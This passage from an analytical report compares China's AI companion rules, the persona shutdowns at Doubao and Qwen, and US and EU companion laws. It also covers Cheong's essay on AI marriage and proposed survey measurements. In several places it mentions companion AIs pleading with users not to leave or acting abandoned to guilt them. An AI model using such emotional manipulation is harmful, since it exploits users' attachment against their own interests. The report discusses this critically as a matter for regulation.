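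| | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a parent's consent for other services under 14 |
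| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on conversations | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) concludes that the final version of the rules is generally easier for companies to follow but protects children more. Dropping the human takeover may also have helped users. Singer and Sheehan report scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private.

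### What the companies did

The Measures don't forbid adults to have an AI partner, but many adults lost theirs anyway. According to Just Security, the two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, gave ten days' notice before shutting down user-built personas. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen 166 million, though only some of them had built a persona. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its personas on 30 June. The companies seem to have found it safer to remove the feature than to work out how to make it comply.

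On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives. Others were angry at losing what they saw as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents of young children were relieved. The Measures require providers to give notice before closing a service but set no minimum notice period. They also let users copy their chat history, though a copy is of little use without a system that can continue the relationship.

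ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. If most users moved to other apps, the closures caused grief without much reducing the number of bonds. China acted before most of the world, but these users had already formed bonds by then.

### Dependence or the birth rate

On the day the Measures came out, CGTN (2026) reported an official as saying that they would promote healthy development of the industry while protecting national security and the public interest. The official also mentioned concerns about mental well-being. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, emphasised dependence and young people's retreat from real relationships. It cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only with AI. Neither Xinhua's report nor the Measures mention births.

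The claim that birth rates motivated China's rules comes from journalists and analysts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that worry about falling births was a core reason for the rules. Compton (2026), in *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*, describes the connection more cautiously. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Journal that Beijing dislikes people having relationships that "could take them out of the marriage market". He imagined a future in which 15 million Chinese women had a chatbot for a partner and no children.

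Sheehan is well informed, but this is an outsider's interpretation. In February, he and Singer had attributed the draft to China's long campaign against gaming and internet addiction and to American suicide cases, without mentioning births. The rules also only partly fit a birth-rate motive. They discourage replacing human contact, but they allow people in their twenties and thirties to have AI partners and encourage AI companions for older people. Officials may well have had births in mind, but there is no public evidence that concern about births determined what went into the rules.

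A birth-rate argument would also need large effects. In the American worked example, the middle scenario lowers births by only about 1%.

### American companion laws

American states have concentrated on self-harm, disclosure and children. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and repeatedly remind them that they are talking to a computer. California's SB 243, which took effect in early 2026, requires companies to disclose that the companion is an AI whenever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm. For users they know are minors, companies must also provide a break reminder every three hours and protection from sexually explicit material. People can sue the company for damages.

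Oregon and Washington have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security reports that, for minors only, these laws also forbid certain manipulative tactics, such as messages in which the AI acts abandoned. The AI could still try to make an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill in 2025 to protect children from chatbots, but in August 2026 Just Security was still calling for federal rules on dependence. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act bans harmful manipulation through techniques people can't consciously detect, and harmful exploitation of weaknesses linked to age or mental condition.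 Geopolitechs interprets these bans as covering companions designed to hook their users. From 2 August 2026, the Act also requires chatbot providers to reveal that their products aren't human (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) traces the difference to assumptions about users. In this account, the New York and California laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want and intervene only in extreme cases, whereas China's draft treats users as vulnerable and the relationship as a matter for society. Singer and Sheehan emphasise enforcement: American companies can choose their own safeguards but may have to pay if someone is hurt, while Chinese companies follow detailed instructions from a central regulator. Neither the American nor the Chinese approach has a track record at scale.

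The American laws barely change a forecast of marriages or births. They may save lives, which is reason enough to have them, but an adult who isn't suicidal and knows that a companion is an AI can bond with it as before.

### Whether a person could marry an AI

Some users already call an AI their husband or wife, and legal marriage would give the AI rights that users can't give it themselves. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) argues against recognising such marriages, but first makes the strongest case for them by imagining a future AI that is far more capable and reliable than present ones.

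In Cheong's story, Brad is a novelist in his sixties who has lived with an AI called Amer since his forties. His only close family is an orphaned nephew, whom he adopted and raised with Amer's help. Brad is starting to forget words. He wants Amer to make his medical decisions if he can't, manage money for the boy and stay in the boy's life after Brad dies. The boy's grandparents sue for custody and demand 28 years of Amer's records. A wife could often refuse to testify, but Amer's memory of everything Brad has confided could become evidence.

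These needs are realistic. Cheong cites research in which about one in four American adults were estranged from a close relative, and doctors already treat patients who have nobody to make medical decisions for them. An AI that has talked with such a patient for decades might be a better guide to their wishes than a court-appointed stranger.

Cheong's first objection is that marriage joins two families, who then help each other through illness and money troubles, and an AI has no family to bring. The second is that a partner who can't leave isn't choosing to stay, so the relationship is closer to a subscription. The third is that the company behind the AI stays involved in the marriage and can read the couple's conversations, alter the AI spouse or end the relationship. Inheritance is a further problem, because AI systems that owned property could together become an economic power with interests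 of their own.

The objection about families is the weakest, since two people without relatives can marry. Cheong answers that such couples still have friends and neighbours who expect them to look after each other, but the law doesn't check whether they do. The objection about the company is much stronger. It would lose some force if Brad ran Amer on his own computer, although the developer's training choices would still affect Amer.

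Cheong would meet needs like Brad's separately. Advance directives, powers of attorney and trusts could cover part of what he wants, and the law could protect companion records because they are intimate, whether or not anyone is married. This seems better because a court can decide that Brad's conversations deserve privacy without also deciding that Amer can inherit his house.

Some legislators want to ban marriage to AI systems in advance. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from marrying a person or another AI. Idaho and Utah already deny AI legal personhood. Such laws would settle who can inherit or make medical decisions, but they would hardly affect how many people bond with AI systems. Akihiko Kondo, for example, held a wedding with Hatsune Miku even though it had no legal force.

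### The case for acting early, and the case against

Those who want early rules on AI romance worry most about young men who have trouble finding a girlfriend. They fear, for example, that a 19-year-old will try an AI girlfriend, stop looking for dates and feel content for a year. When he starts looking again, real women may seem distant and unresponsive by comparison, so he goes back to the AI. He might have wanted children, and he could end up without any even though he never decided against having them.

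Advocates add that companies have little reason to prevent this, because an app that sends its users to find human partners will lose them. They also argue that social media's harm to young people became apparent only about ten years after the products had spread. They therefore think companies should have to show in long trials that AI partners are good for young people before selling to millions of them. One proposal would stop AI romance companies from accepting new users under 30, with exceptions for cases such as a therapist's recommendation.

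The liberty objection is that adults may choose whom or what to love, even if fewer babies result. People once used the birth rate as an argument against accepting gay relationships, and many other new ways of living have also reduced marriage without anyone requiring a trial first. If a government wants more children, it can help people who already want them. Geopolitechs applies a version of this objection even to minors. Under China's draft, a worried parent could have had a 16-year-old's whole history with an AI deleted, even if the teenager had confided in it for years.

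The evidence is also too weak to justify a ban for adults. Nobody has measured *d*, and the trials so far are compatible with a value near zero. Some users in Chen and Hiniker's interviews grew more confident with people, and a minimum age of 30 would have kept that benefit from them. A ban on romance apps would not cover people who fall in love with an assistant they were using for something else.

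Some rules are worth adopting despite the weak evidence, because they would do little harm even if AI companions turn out to be harmless. They could require providers to let users leave without the companion pleading with them to stay, give several months' notice before withdrawing a companion, and let users take their history and character settings elsewhere. They could also require providers to ask permission before passing on private conversations, which would matter in a sale like Character.AI's. These rules make sense in all three scenarios and would not break existing bonds. A ban on virtual partners for minors would do more harm, since some teenagers would lose a source of comfort, but it could prevent bonds from forming before people have ever dated, when AI companions could be most likely to displace human relationships.

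Broader limits on adults should depend on what researchers find.

### Measurements that would change the decision

Surveys should first measure the bonded share, using the same question every year. If the share is 2% now, it will be about 2.2% in 2030 on the low path, 3.2% on the middle path and 4.3% on the high path. A survey the size of Pew's includes roughly 1,700 people aged 20 to 39, which gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points. It could distinguish the high path from the low one by 2030, but probably not the middle path from either. By 2033 the three figures would be 2.4%, 4.5% and 7.7%, which are much easier to tell apart.

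China's closures can be used to test whether restrictions reduce bonds with AI or only move them elsewhere. As a baseline, Caixin Global's *China proposes limits on AI companion apps to curb addiction* (2025) reports that the research firm QuestMobile counted 70.3 million active users of AI social apps in November 2025.

The thresholds below are judgements, not established values.

| What to measure | Who could supply it | What would change the decision |
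|---|---|---|
| Bonded share at ages 20 to 39 | Pew or AP-NORC, by asking whom people turn to first and would most mind losing | If it doubles by 2030, prepare for the high scenario |
| Displacement rate | The UK AI Security Institute, through a two-year trial with about 16,000 single adults | A rate of 20% or more would justify limits on companions for adults |
| How long bonds last | Pew or AP-NORC, by interviewing the same people again | If most bonds last five years or more, expect lost partnerships and births, not just delays |
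| Whether users move after a closure | QuestMobile's user counts and the safety reports that Chinese providers file | If at least half move to another companion within six months, closing one kind of product is ineffective |
| Largest provider's share of bonds | The same surveys, by asking which system the bond is with | If it exceeds half, put rules on notice and moving companions first |
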